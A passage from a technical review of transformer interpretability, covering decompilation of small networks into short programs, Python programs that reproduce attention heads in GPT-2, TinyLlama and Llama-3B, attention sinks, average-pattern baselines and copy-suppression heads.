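Researchers usually try to explain a behaviour by looking for a circuit, and the pruning step in decompiling comes from this work. But circuits are often specific to one sentence template or input length. In copying, the relevant token could be anywhere, so a circuit drawn over positions would need a connection from every position to the answer. The program needs only one `aggregate`, which works for any length. The program also specifies the operation each part performs, which researchers would have to work out themselves from a circuit.

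Networks with different circuits can also produce the same program. The researchers trained ten networks on the most-frequent-letter task from different random starts. Pruning left seven different graphs of connections, but all ten networks produced the same program, because the program doesn't depend on which head or layer does the averaging. This happened to some degree in four of the eight tasks. In sorting, though, all ten networks had the same graph but produced two different programs.

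### Is a failure a fact about the network?

Huang and colleagues argue that when decompilation fails on a network that doesn't length-generalize, the network probably relies on shortcuts for which no short program exists. Another possible explanation is that such a program exists, but the pipeline is too limited to find it or D-RASP is too limited to express it.

Their explanation has some support. The networks that failed have architectures similar to those of the ones that succeeded. A copying network saved late in training, with 99.9% accuracy on short inputs and 81% on the longest ones, couldn't be decompiled, but the finished version could be, and it was 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs. The researchers also pruned the failed networks with ordinary layer normalisation left in place, which removes the most restrictive assumption, and most of them still needed a large share of their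 connections.

The five length-generalizing languages that failed are harder to explain in this way. All five networks needed real layer normalisation. One was for brackets nested at most three deep, although the networks for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled. Changing a 4 to a 3 in the depth-four rules gives a correct program for depth three. The depth-three network may have learned something else, but it was 100% accurate on every range of lengths, so a failed decompilation isn't enough evidence to call its method a shortcut. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program when layer normalisation can't be replaced, and say that this appears to be uncommon.

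Another of the five fits their view better. In strings that end in a 0 followed only by 2s, the network has to remember the last symbol that wasn't a 2, which theory predicts C-RASP can't express. The network got every test string right, but the researchers suspect their test strings were too easy.

Retraining the networks from ten random starts per task also produced exceptions in both directions to the link between length generalization and decompilation. On copying with unique pairs, all ten networks length-generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three bit strings and requires the majority bit of each, none of the ten length-generalized, yet two could be decompiled.

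The choice of test inputs also affects whether a program can be recovered. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including the network's errors on lengths it never saw in training. The researchers took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. Three of them could then be decompiled, so their methods on familiar lengths were simple enough to extract, and decompilation had failed before because they behaved unpredictably on long inputs. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still brought match accuracy close to zero.

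A program can also exactly describe a network that relies on shortcuts. The 300-line sorting program from Friedman and colleagues does this, although it guesses from a few positions. A failed decompilation therefore shows at most that the network has no *short* program in D-RASP. If we attribute every failure on a poorly generalizing network to the network, no such failure can count against the method.

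An independent test would use networks whose programs are known in advance but whose weights look ordinary, like those that Gupta and colleagues trained. If the pipeline failed on one of these, the pipeline would be at fault. Theory can also help. Hahn, one of the pipeline's designers, describes in a talk abstract an algorithm that decides whether transformers will length-generalize on a given regular language (one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise). The algorithm needs only the definition of the language, without training or decompiling a network, but it can't determine which method a particular network has learned.

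For now, I put more weight on the successes than on the failures. If a three-line program reproduces at least 90% of a network's answers on inputs three times as long as those it was trained on, that is strong evidence that the network uses a simple method, but a failure could have several causes.

### What about language models?

Huang and colleagues haven't applied the method to large language models. They don't expect a whole model to reduce to a short program, because it learns grammar, facts and many tasks at once, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models, are the best reason to think so, but nobody has yet extracted one with this method.

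Position encodings are an obstacle too. The translation assumes that the model adds a separate vector for each position to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, which is why `pos` can be a variable of its own. Many newer models, including the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied, rotate queries and keys instead. The score for two tokens then depends on the distance between them, so a single token-by-token table would not be enough. Many of the extracted programs don't use `pos`, which suggests that some of the approach could carry over to these models, but this is untested.

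The size of the raw program is another problem. The count that gives 16 million lines for four layers of four heads gives about $6 \times 10^{32}$ for the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. Pruning in rounds avoids writing out all these lines, but it depends on the first round removing most of the network. That is plausible for a network that only sorts numbers, but much less so for one that has to handle any text. Hayes and colleagues avoid the problem by writing a separate program for each attention head of a language model, without trying to explain the model as a whole.

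## How well do Python programs reproduce the attention heads of language models?

Hayes and colleagues looked for programs that reproduce the attention heads of four publicly available models. GPT-2 (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (672) predict the next token, while BERT-base (144) fills in missing words. All four are small by the standards of 2026, but they handle ordinary text and were not trained to be easy to interpret.

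### From attention weights to a program

The method deals with one head at a time:

1. Run the model on a sample of sentences and record the head's attention patterns.
2. Summarise the patterns in a prompt, and have a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o) write a Python function that reproduces them.
3. Show the language model the cases its function got most wrong, and have it revise the function once.
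4. Put the functions for all heads into one library, score them against every head on new sentences, and keep the best one for each head, whichever head it was written for.

The library contains fewer than 1,000 programs and cost about $150 to generate.

One of the published prompts concerns a head in GPT-2's first layer. It lists attention weights for several sentences, sorted into four groups from strongest to weakest, with samples from each group. The language model therefore also sees weak attention. In the first sentence, which is about a girl called Lily, every token gives at least 0.96 of its attention to itself. The simplest function that fits would be something like this:

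```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    pattern = np.eye(len(tokens))    # each token reads only from itself
    return tokens, pattern
```

A function in which each token reads from every copy of itself would fit just as well, because no token in the sentence occurs twice. Telling the two functions apart requires a sentence with a repeated token, so the choice of examples matters as much for programs as it does for English labels.

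The function takes only the sentence as input. It can call a grammar parser but can't read the residual stream, which makes it easy to run but limits what it can describe. It can't describe a head like the one in Claude that responded to "Ivory Coast" in a text about Zambia, unless it can compute from the text what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream.

The project began with much simpler programs. *ViewLLM*, an August 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, shows one function that makes each token attend to the next one and another that spreads attention over later punctuation. Both require a model whose tokens can attend to later tokens, such as BERT. Another function on the page fits a weighted sum of several programs to a head. This would suit heads that mix behaviours, such as the previous-token head that also attends to punctuation and line breaks, but readers would have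 to follow the weights as well as the code.

### Intersection-over-union

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its attention pattern $\hat A$ with the real pattern $A$ by intersection-over-union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

The top adds up the attention that both patterns place on the same cell, and the bottom adds up the larger of the two values in each cell. Take a three-token text, a head that mostly reads from the previous token, and the Python function for a previous-token head:

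| Position | Real head | Program | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The IoU is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. The first row matches automatically, because the first token of a next-token model can only read from itself. Without that row, the score would be 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The first row affects the score less in longer texts.

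IoU looks stricter than it is. Every row sums to 1 in both patterns, so if $m$ is the average share of attention that the two place in the same cells, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{m}{2 - m}, \qquad m = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}} .$$

An IoU of 0.70 therefore means that about 82% of the attention overlaps.

Unlike correlation, IoU is sensitive to scale, so a program scores well only if it predicts how strongly a head attends as well as where. A program that predicts 1 for the previous token when the head gives it only 0.6 has an IoU of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

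### The fits

For some heads, the best program reaches an IoU of 0.99. The averages are lower, and Hayes and colleagues report them inconsistently, even in the newest version of the paper, from October 2026.

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU of the program written for the head | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Mean IoU of the best program, according to the appendix | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mean IoU of the best program, according to the main text | 0.69 | 0.74 |
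| Heads for which another head's program fits better | 95.8% | 99.9% |

Converted to overlapping attention, the best programs' scores are 76% and 80% in the appendix, and 82% and 85% in the main text. The abstract gives an average above 75% IoU across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, measured on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. If every head counts equally, Llama-3B's heads would have to average at least 77% to reach this with the main text's figures, and 86% with the appendix's. Yet the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as stronger. The researchers presumably measured some of these averages on different sentences or with different versions of the library. Until they explain the difference, the lower figures are safer to use.

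The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704 were best matched by the program written for them. With several hundred programs in the library, chance would produce about one such match in TinyLlama. The language model that wrote the programs was evidently poor at inferring what a particular TinyLlama head does from a summary of its attention, even with a second try. But its programs covered a useful variety of general patterns, and explaining a head depended mostly on searching the library for a program that fit.

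This isn't necessarily a weakness, because a program that fits a head well predicts its attention well wherever the program came from, and a library can be reused for new models with almost no extra work. But the search can only match heads that behave like a program already in the library. A head that does something unusual needs a new program, and writing programs for individual heads worked badly.

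BERT had the worst fits, with low scores for most heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that filling in missing words requires more varied and abstract attention than predicting the next one. The format may also lower BERT's scores, because a program for a next-token model automatically gets every cell for a later position right, while a program for BERT has to predict those cells.

In Llama-3B, a few groups of programs account for nearly all the heads. The fits suggest that the library often contains the right general behaviour but not the exact variant. According to the caption of the figure that shows this, heads within a group can differ a lot: many tokens attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

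### Running the models on programs

Good overlap doesn't guarantee that a program captures the attention the model depends on, since the missing 20% could be the important part. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced a head's attention pattern with the program's while the model ran. They kept the head's value and output matrices, so the original weights still determined what information the head moved from the positions given by the program.

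The researchers replaced attention heads with Python programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They then measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which would increase a perplexity of 20 to 23.2.

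In one comparison, each replaced head got a wrong program, chosen at random from a different category than the head's best match. For example, a head that reads from the first token might get a program about punctuation. The other comparison was zero-ablation, which deletes the head's output. The researchers also tested the models on 200 questions from each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. This table shows the accuracy with wrong programs in 25% of the heads, averaged over three random draws.

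| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | GPT-2 (%) | TinyLlama (%) | Llama-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 25 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 56.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 32.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 52.7 | 55.3 | 52.3 |

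Hayes and colleagues found that they could replace 30% to 40% of Llama-3B's attention heads with the best-fitting programs without losing accuracy. Replacing a quarter of the heads with the wrong programs lowered accuracy to near chance on all six benchmarks, so the model can't work with just any attention pattern.

The categories were not cleanly separate. The researchers had set a limit of 0.4 IoU on how similar the average patterns of two categories could be, and the categories in all three models exceeded it. Some "wrong" programs may therefore have been nearly right. That would make it harder for the best-fitting programs to outperform them, so the overlap doesn't undermine the result, but it makes the size of the difference hard to interpret.

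### Do the programs capture 30% to 40% of the heads?

Hayes and colleagues conclude from the benchmark results that their method can "almost completely capture" what up to 30% to 40% of heads do. Their own comparison with deletion is the best reason to doubt this. Replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting the same heads, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model does equally well without a head, its accuracy can't show that a program has captured what the head does.

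The researchers acknowledge that, for the heads that are easiest to remove, replacing a head with a program gives about the same results as deleting it. Programs do better only once the replacements include heads whose removal affects benchmark scores. The researchers also suggest that the slight improvement some models showed at low replacement levels may be a pruning effect, in which the model benefits from losing the head. They describe the overlap between programs and deletion only for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, so the best benchmark evidence for the programs comes from Llama-3B.

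A real accuracy loss of three or four percentage points could also easily go unnoticed on any one benchmark, because with 200 questions and an accuracy around 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction. A model as small as GPT-2 already scores close to guessing on some of the benchmarks, so it has little accuracy to lose there.

A language model can get much worse at predicting text while its benchmark scores fall only slightly. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that attend most to the first token, without retraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, a pruning ratio of 25% raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 2.9 points on PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the three benchmarks that Hayes and colleagues also used. So the 16% rise in perplexity in Hayes and colleagues' experiment is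 more informative than the stable benchmark scores. A rise that large with only 25% of the heads replaced doesn't fit well with the phrase "almost completely".

Hayes and colleagues also report that the better a program fits a head, the less perplexity rises when the program replaces it. This correlation could arise because the programs capture what the heads do, or because the heads with the simplest patterns, which are easier for programs to fit, are the least important. In the second case, deleting the heads would show the same correlation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare how much perplexity rises when they replace each head and when they delete it.

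### Heads with nothing to fetch

Many heads have very simple patterns because they use the first token as an attention sink when no other token has useful information. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites an estimate by Gu and colleagues that more than 70% of heads show this behaviour. A one-line program that always attends to the first token fits such a head very well.

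Suppose an induction head processes a text of 100 tokens. At 95 positions the current token is new, so the head attends to the first token. At the other five, it has something to copy. A program that always attends to the first token is right in 95 rows and wrong in five. Each wrong row adds 0 to the top of the fraction and 2 to the bottom, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{95}{95 + 2 \times 5} = 0.90 .$$

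The program gets an excellent score even though it fails to reproduce the head's only function. A second program might find all five copies but send its surplus attention to the wrong place in 15 other rows. It would score 85/115, or 0.74, so the search through the library would choose the first program.

Attention sinks also explain why replacing a head with the program "attend to the first token" can have nearly the same effect as deleting the head. The first token's value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends only to that token writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Wrong programs do much more harm, because they make an idle head read from tokens with ordinary values and add irrelevant information to the stream. A first-token program therefore beats the wrong programs easily, even if it describes no computation.

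Idle heads probably don't account for the whole 30% to 40%, though. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many heads they could switch off in 14 models while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, within 1% of the original. Choosing the heads separately for each input, they could switch off about 12% on average, but only about 8% in Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues also used. The results aren't directly comparable, because MMLU is a harder test than the six benchmarks and the 1% limit is strict. Still, they suggest that many of the heads Hayes and colleagues replaced in Llama-3.2-3B weren't idle.

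The same study shows that attention patterns alone are a poor guide to which heads are idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of identifying idle heads. In most models, the best method measured the average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best measure identified 17.1% of heads as removable, while attention to the first token identified 8.6%. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 8.3% and 0.4%. A head can have a varied attention pattern even if its output has no significant effect, and a program that reproduces the pattern still gets full credit under IoU.

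Models that process images and sound along with text also have sink heads. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that deleting these heads one at a time sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, even among heads with similarly strong attention to the sink. The first token's value may therefore carry something useful in some heads. A program that attends to the first token has an advantage over deletion because it would preserve this contribution, but a reader couldn't learn from its one line of code what the contribution is.

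Whether a head is idle can also depend on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work in which deleting a single head of Llama-2-7B could affect the model differently on Wikipedia articles than on text from GitHub, a code-sharing website. TinyStories consists of short stories in a small vocabulary, so a head that handles code, tables or citations has nothing to do there, and a first-token program could describe it almost perfectly. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues wrote that they still wanted to study whether heads do the same thing across all types of sentences.

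The scoring could correct for this by leaving out the rows in which the real head gives most of its attention to a sink. In the induction example, only five rows would remain, and the first-token program would score 0 while the second program would score 1. The scoring could instead weight each cell by the size of the value vector at that position, so that a program gets little credit for attention that adds little to the head's output. The first option needs a threshold and the second needs the model's value vectors, but both would still compare a program's attention pattern with the real one.

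### A baseline that ignores the text

A program such as "read from the previous token" uses the positions of the tokens but not their content, so it gives the same attention pattern for every text of the same length. To test how well such patterns can reproduce a head, one can average the head's attention over many texts and use the average as a surrogate.

For any fixed pattern $P$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

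$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - P \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - \bar A \rVert^2 + \lVert P - \bar A \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average pattern. The first part measures how much the head's attention varies between texts, and no fixed pattern can reduce it. The second part is zero only if $P$ is the average. By this measure, a program has to use the words in the text to beat the average pattern. (IoU uses a different measure of error, so a fixed program could have a slightly higher IoU than the average.)

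In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, the same as GPT-2. They picked the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced each head's pattern with an approximation of its average. Their aim was to save computation rather than explain the heads, since a fixed pattern doesn't need queries and keys. Replacing the patterns after training raised perplexity by 8.2%.

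This is half the 16% that Hayes and colleagues measured with 25% of heads replaced by programs. The comparison is loose, because the 16% is an average over three other models, and each group selected heads to suit its own method. Li and colleagues also trained their model on far less text than the developers of Llama-3B used. But the result shows that surrogates that don't depend on the words at all can replace a quarter of the heads with little damage. Researchers would need to replace the same heads of the same model twice, once with programs and once with average patterns, to credit the programs with describing how heads respond to text, and this comparison is missing.

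The average patterns aren't explanations in a useful sense. Each one consists of two lists of numbers, one for how attractive each position is and one for how attractive each distance is:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\big(\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k}\big)}$$

For texts of 4,096 tokens, that makes 8,192 numbers per head. A one-line program that does equally well would be a much better description, even if it also ignores the words. An average pattern is more useful as a baseline than as a description. Comparing it with a short position-based program shows how much accuracy the short program loses.

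The 36 heads spread their attention widely. They were not attention sinks, since they gave only 0.023% of their attention to the first token on average. About 19% went to the 64 most recent tokens, compared with about 41% for other heads in the same layers. The 36 heads seem to aggregate over a long stretch of text without singling out particular words. For such a head, "average everything so far" may well be a correct program. A simple pattern therefore doesn't always mean that a head is idle or would score low for importance.

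A model can also adapt to a replacement if training continues afterwards. When Li and colleagues replaced the 36 heads at a point between 25% and 60% of the way through training, the final perplexity was only about 0.7% higher than in an unchanged model. With half of all heads replaced at the midpoint, it was about 2.5% higher, compared with 3.0% when they deleted the same heads instead. Hayes and colleagues did not train their models further after replacing heads, which is the right choice for testing a description, because good performance after further training could mean that the rest of the model has learned to work around a wrong program.

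Replacing heads with average patterns, without retraining, also caused little loss in a larger model when few heads were replaced. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, replacing 10% of the heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The losses grew when more heads were replaced.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used a different average, which does depend on the words. For each head, they averaged the attention that one token type, such as "October", gives to another, such as "was", over a whole corpus. They then replaced every head with its average in Pythia models of three sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Early in training, this did not change the models' loss on real text. Around the time induction heads appeared, the real models began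 to do better than the averaged ones.

In a trained model, the difference between a head and its average indicates how much the head responds to the particular context. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by this difference and found known in-context learning heads at the top, along with heads that depend on position or track content. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its input, and induction heads are one way of doing it. The top-ranked heads are the hardest test for Python programs and also where a program could add the most, because neither a first-token rule nor a table of average attention between words can reproduce them. The RASP induction program is only three lines long, and researchers could run a Python version on any text and compare it with a real induction head at the positions where the head has something to copy.

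Hayes and colleagues don't claim to have explained any model completely. A substantial share of heads have a best IoU below 0.60, meaning that less than 75% of the attention overlaps, and they attribute most of the accuracy lost at high replacement levels to these heads. They also note that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex. As a remedy, they propose giving the language model several rounds of revision with better feedback. That feedback would have to include what the head does at the few positions where it matters, since a program can score 0.90 without reproducing that behavior.

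## Can a description also cover what a head copies and writes?

The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues predict where a head reads, but two heads can read from the same words and do opposite things with them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found heads like this in GPT-2 small. Its test sentences mention two people, one twice, and stop just before a name. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Three heads in the later layers read from "Mary" and raise its score. Two others also read from the names but lower the score of whichever name they read.

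To separate copying from reading, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into scores for the next token. This simulates a head that reads from that name alone. For each of the three copying heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two suppressing heads, they reversed the sign of the scores first, and the name was then in the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. *MURANO* (2026) reports a rerun in which the same five heads had the largest effects.

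A program that fits the attention pattern of a copying head could fit a suppressing head just as well. Replacing the pattern in a running model wouldn't reveal the difference either, because Hayes and colleagues left each head's value and output matrices in place.

In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, two heads both attend to the previous token but seem to write to quite different parts of the residual stream, so later components may be able to distinguish their outputs.

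*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls what a head copies and writes its opaque half, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, but the numbers in a value vector needn't correspond to anything a person could name. In some heads, though, this half is easier to describe than where the head reads. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches line endings by sound has a complicated rule for where to read, but Luger and colleagues found that it then copies exactly as an ordinary induction head does, reading a line break and making a line break more likely.

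Elhelo and Geva use only a head's weights to describe what it copies and writes, including what it suppresses. To test a head for "country to capital", they check how often the correct capital is among the tokens the head promotes most for each country. To test whether it suppresses capitals, they reverse the sign. Across the models they studied, between 20% and 36% of the heads they could classify suppress at least one such relation, so a description that doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression will often be badly wrong. Their scores usually agree well with what heads write on real prompts, but not always. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals and only 0.36 for the last letter of a word.

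### Rules that connect reading and writing

After the Transformer Programs, Friedman and colleagues described both halves of a head together in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Their rules specify which pairs of earlier and current words make a feature of the head's output more or less active.

They derive the rules by multiplying out brackets, as in decompiling, but with sparse-autoencoder features in place of `token` and `pos`. Leaving out a small error, the residual stream at position $s$ is a sum of feature directions $d_k$, each multiplied by how active that feature is:

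$$x_s = \sum_k f_k(x_s)\, d_k$$

Substituting this into the match between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $s$ gives

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_s) = \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_i)\, f_k(x_s)\; \underbrace{d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k}_{\text{attention score}(q,k)} .$$

The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current position attracts the head to feature $k$ at an earlier one. The other half works in the same way. If $u$ is the direction of an output feature and $A_{is}$ is the attention from $i$ to $s$, that feature's activation depends on

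$$\sum_s A_{is} \sum_k f_k(x_s)\; \underbrace{d_k^\top W_V^\top u}_{\text{value score}(k)} .$$

The value score measures how much the head raises or lowers the output feature when it reads feature $k$. Researchers can compute both scores from the weights and the feature directions without running the model.

A skip-gram rule combines a high attention score with a positive value score. The output feature becomes active if $k$ occurred earlier and $q$ occurs now. One feature in GPT-2's first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier, as in "If you want to take the risk, then". An English label for this feature might be "conditional sentences". The rule is more specific because it also predicts activity when "If" and "then" belong to unrelated sentences, which a researcher could test.

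An absence rule describes an earlier word that suppresses the feature. Another first-layer feature is normally active at "com" in a web address, after "://", but not if "twitter" also appears. Here are the scores for both features:

| Output feature | Earlier word | Value score | Current word | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If … then | If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| Web address | :// | 0.119 | com | 0.079 |
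| Web address | twitter | −0.007 | com | 0.097 |

The value score for "twitter" is almost zero, so "twitter" must suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". If "://" normally gets half of the attention, it contributes 0.5 × 0.119, or 0.060. If "twitter" then takes half of that attention, the total falls to 0.25 × 0.119 − 0.25 × 0.007, or 0.028, and 94% of the drop comes from the lost attention. A person reading the feature's top examples would see web addresses and have no reason to suspect that "twitter" is an exception.

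Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. Suppose $c$ earlier tokens match the query equally well, with score $z$, and an attention sink also has score $z$. If all other scores are low enough to ignore, the matching tokens together receive

$$\frac{c\,e^{z}}{c\,e^{z} + e^{z}} = \frac{c}{c+1}$$

of the attention. The share is 1/2 for one match, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, so a feature that needs a share above 0.7 becomes active at the third match. This is the same trick that lets a RASP program count with a start marker. It works best for small numbers, because going from nine matches to ten raises the share by only 0.009.

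A head can also compare two counts. If $d$ other tokens match equally well but have the opposite value, the total is proportional to $(c-d)/(c+d+1)$, which is positive exactly when $c$ is larger than $d$. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting in GPT-2, including a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times.

### How well the rules fit

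Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 text prefixes that activated it most and 100 random ones that didn't activate it (150 of each, according to the appendix). They used half the prefixes to choose rules and the rest to test them.

The autoencoder for the head's input has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. So for each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores, and for each of these, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much each pair affected the output on the training prefixes. Ranking by effect found more of the active prefixes with a short list, but also produced more false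 alarms.

Around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers need more rules and still fit worse, possibly because the input features are a poor starting point there. The test is fairly lenient because random inactive prefixes rarely look like active ones, so it often doesn't penalize rules that are too broad. English labels written from top examples have the same problem. The test also counts any single matching rule as a prediction of activity, so accounting for "twitter" can't improve a description's score.

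The paper gives three different figures for how common absence rules are. In the abstract, they are present in over a fourth of first-layer features. In the introduction, over a third of skip-gram features have at least one suppressing word, or distractor, as early as the first layer. In the results, a majority of skip-gram features have one, with no restriction to the first layer. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it has only a chart by layer and a note that absence rules become more common in higher layers. All three could be true, since a share above a third is also above a fourth, and the majority could refer to all layers together. The definition also varies, because the main text starts from the earlier word with the highest value score, while the appendix starts from the pair with the highest product of the two scores.

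All these figures probably overstate how much absence rules matter in practice. A feature counts if any of the thousands of input features gets more attention than the skip-gram's earlier word and has a value score even slightly below zero. In real text, 5% to 25% of examples that contain a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor.

However, features are less active on average in texts that contain the distractors. For first-layer features, the researchers also added one to four copies of the distractor to the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. Average activation fell as they added more copies. Any extra word takes some attention from the others, so repeating the test with random words would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor itself.

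These rules suit heads that look for particular words better than heads that shift information. Friedman and colleagues search for a single feature that both attracts a head's attention and determines what it writes. In a previous-token head, position attracts the attention and the word at that position determines the output, so no single feature does both.

The extracted rules also don't fully specify what a head writes. The abstract gives the example of a Canadian city followed by "speaks", which makes "English" more likely. But the right-hand side of an extracted rule is an output feature, which the researchers don't translate into tokens. They suggest describing it from examples. A reader learns when the feature is active but still needs something like an English label to know what it means.

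*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains attention through pairs of features, but one prompt at a time. This shows which features were responsible in that prompt, whereas Friedman and colleagues want rules that hold for any text. Researchers who study one connection at a time can easily miss competition between words. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have detected a head that attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise.

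### Testing a verbal description by removing everything else

One of the two suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues found is L10H7, a head in one of GPT-2 small's last layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what it does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The description has three steps:

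1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence.
3. It lowers that token's score.

The weights support both parts of this account. When the researchers simulated the head reading a single token, for 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token it read was among the ten whose scores fell most. When they simulated a strong prediction of a single token, the head matched best with that same token in 96% of cases.

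They then turned the description into an experiment. Wherever L10H7 was active, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{description only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

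Here $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) from the original predictions. Removing the head means replacing its direct effect on the output with an average. The description accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

| What the researchers restricted | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only where the head reads | 95.2% |
| Only what it writes | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the loss comes from the restriction on writing, so the head must write more than "less of this token". But the two restrictions aren't equally strict. For the tokens that remained, the researchers kept the head's real attention weights, and they don't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts. A stricter test that also simplified the queries recovered less of the effect. The 76.9% therefore doesn't measure how well a complete program would do. In pseudocode, the description looks like this:

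```
for each position in the text:
    guesses = what the model predicts before this head acts
    for each earlier token among the 5% with the strongest guesses:
        lower that token's score, by more if it gets more attention
```

The last line doesn't specify an amount, and computing `guesses` requires running the ten layers before the head. A Python function that receives only the sentence, like those of Hayes and colleagues, couldn't compute `guesses` without containing most of GPT-2. Still, three short English steps were precise enough for an experiment to measure what they leave out.

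Copy suppression also helps explain why, in the *MURANO* rerun, replacing the three copying heads' outputs with their averages left the correct name's lead over the other name almost unchanged (3.48 before and 3.52 after). When the copying heads no longer promote "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which makes up part of the difference. The unchanged lead therefore doesn't show that the copying heads do nothing. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two suppressing heads. Other heads also start copying the name, by a mechanism the researchers don't fully understand.

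It is unclear why a network would learn to suppress its own predictions. McDougall and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that suppression corrects for careless copying learned earlier in training. The order of events reported in *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) fits this explanation. Early in training, Pythia models tend to predict the repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter version picks the correct one only 32% of the time. At that stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gives it less than 1% of its attention.

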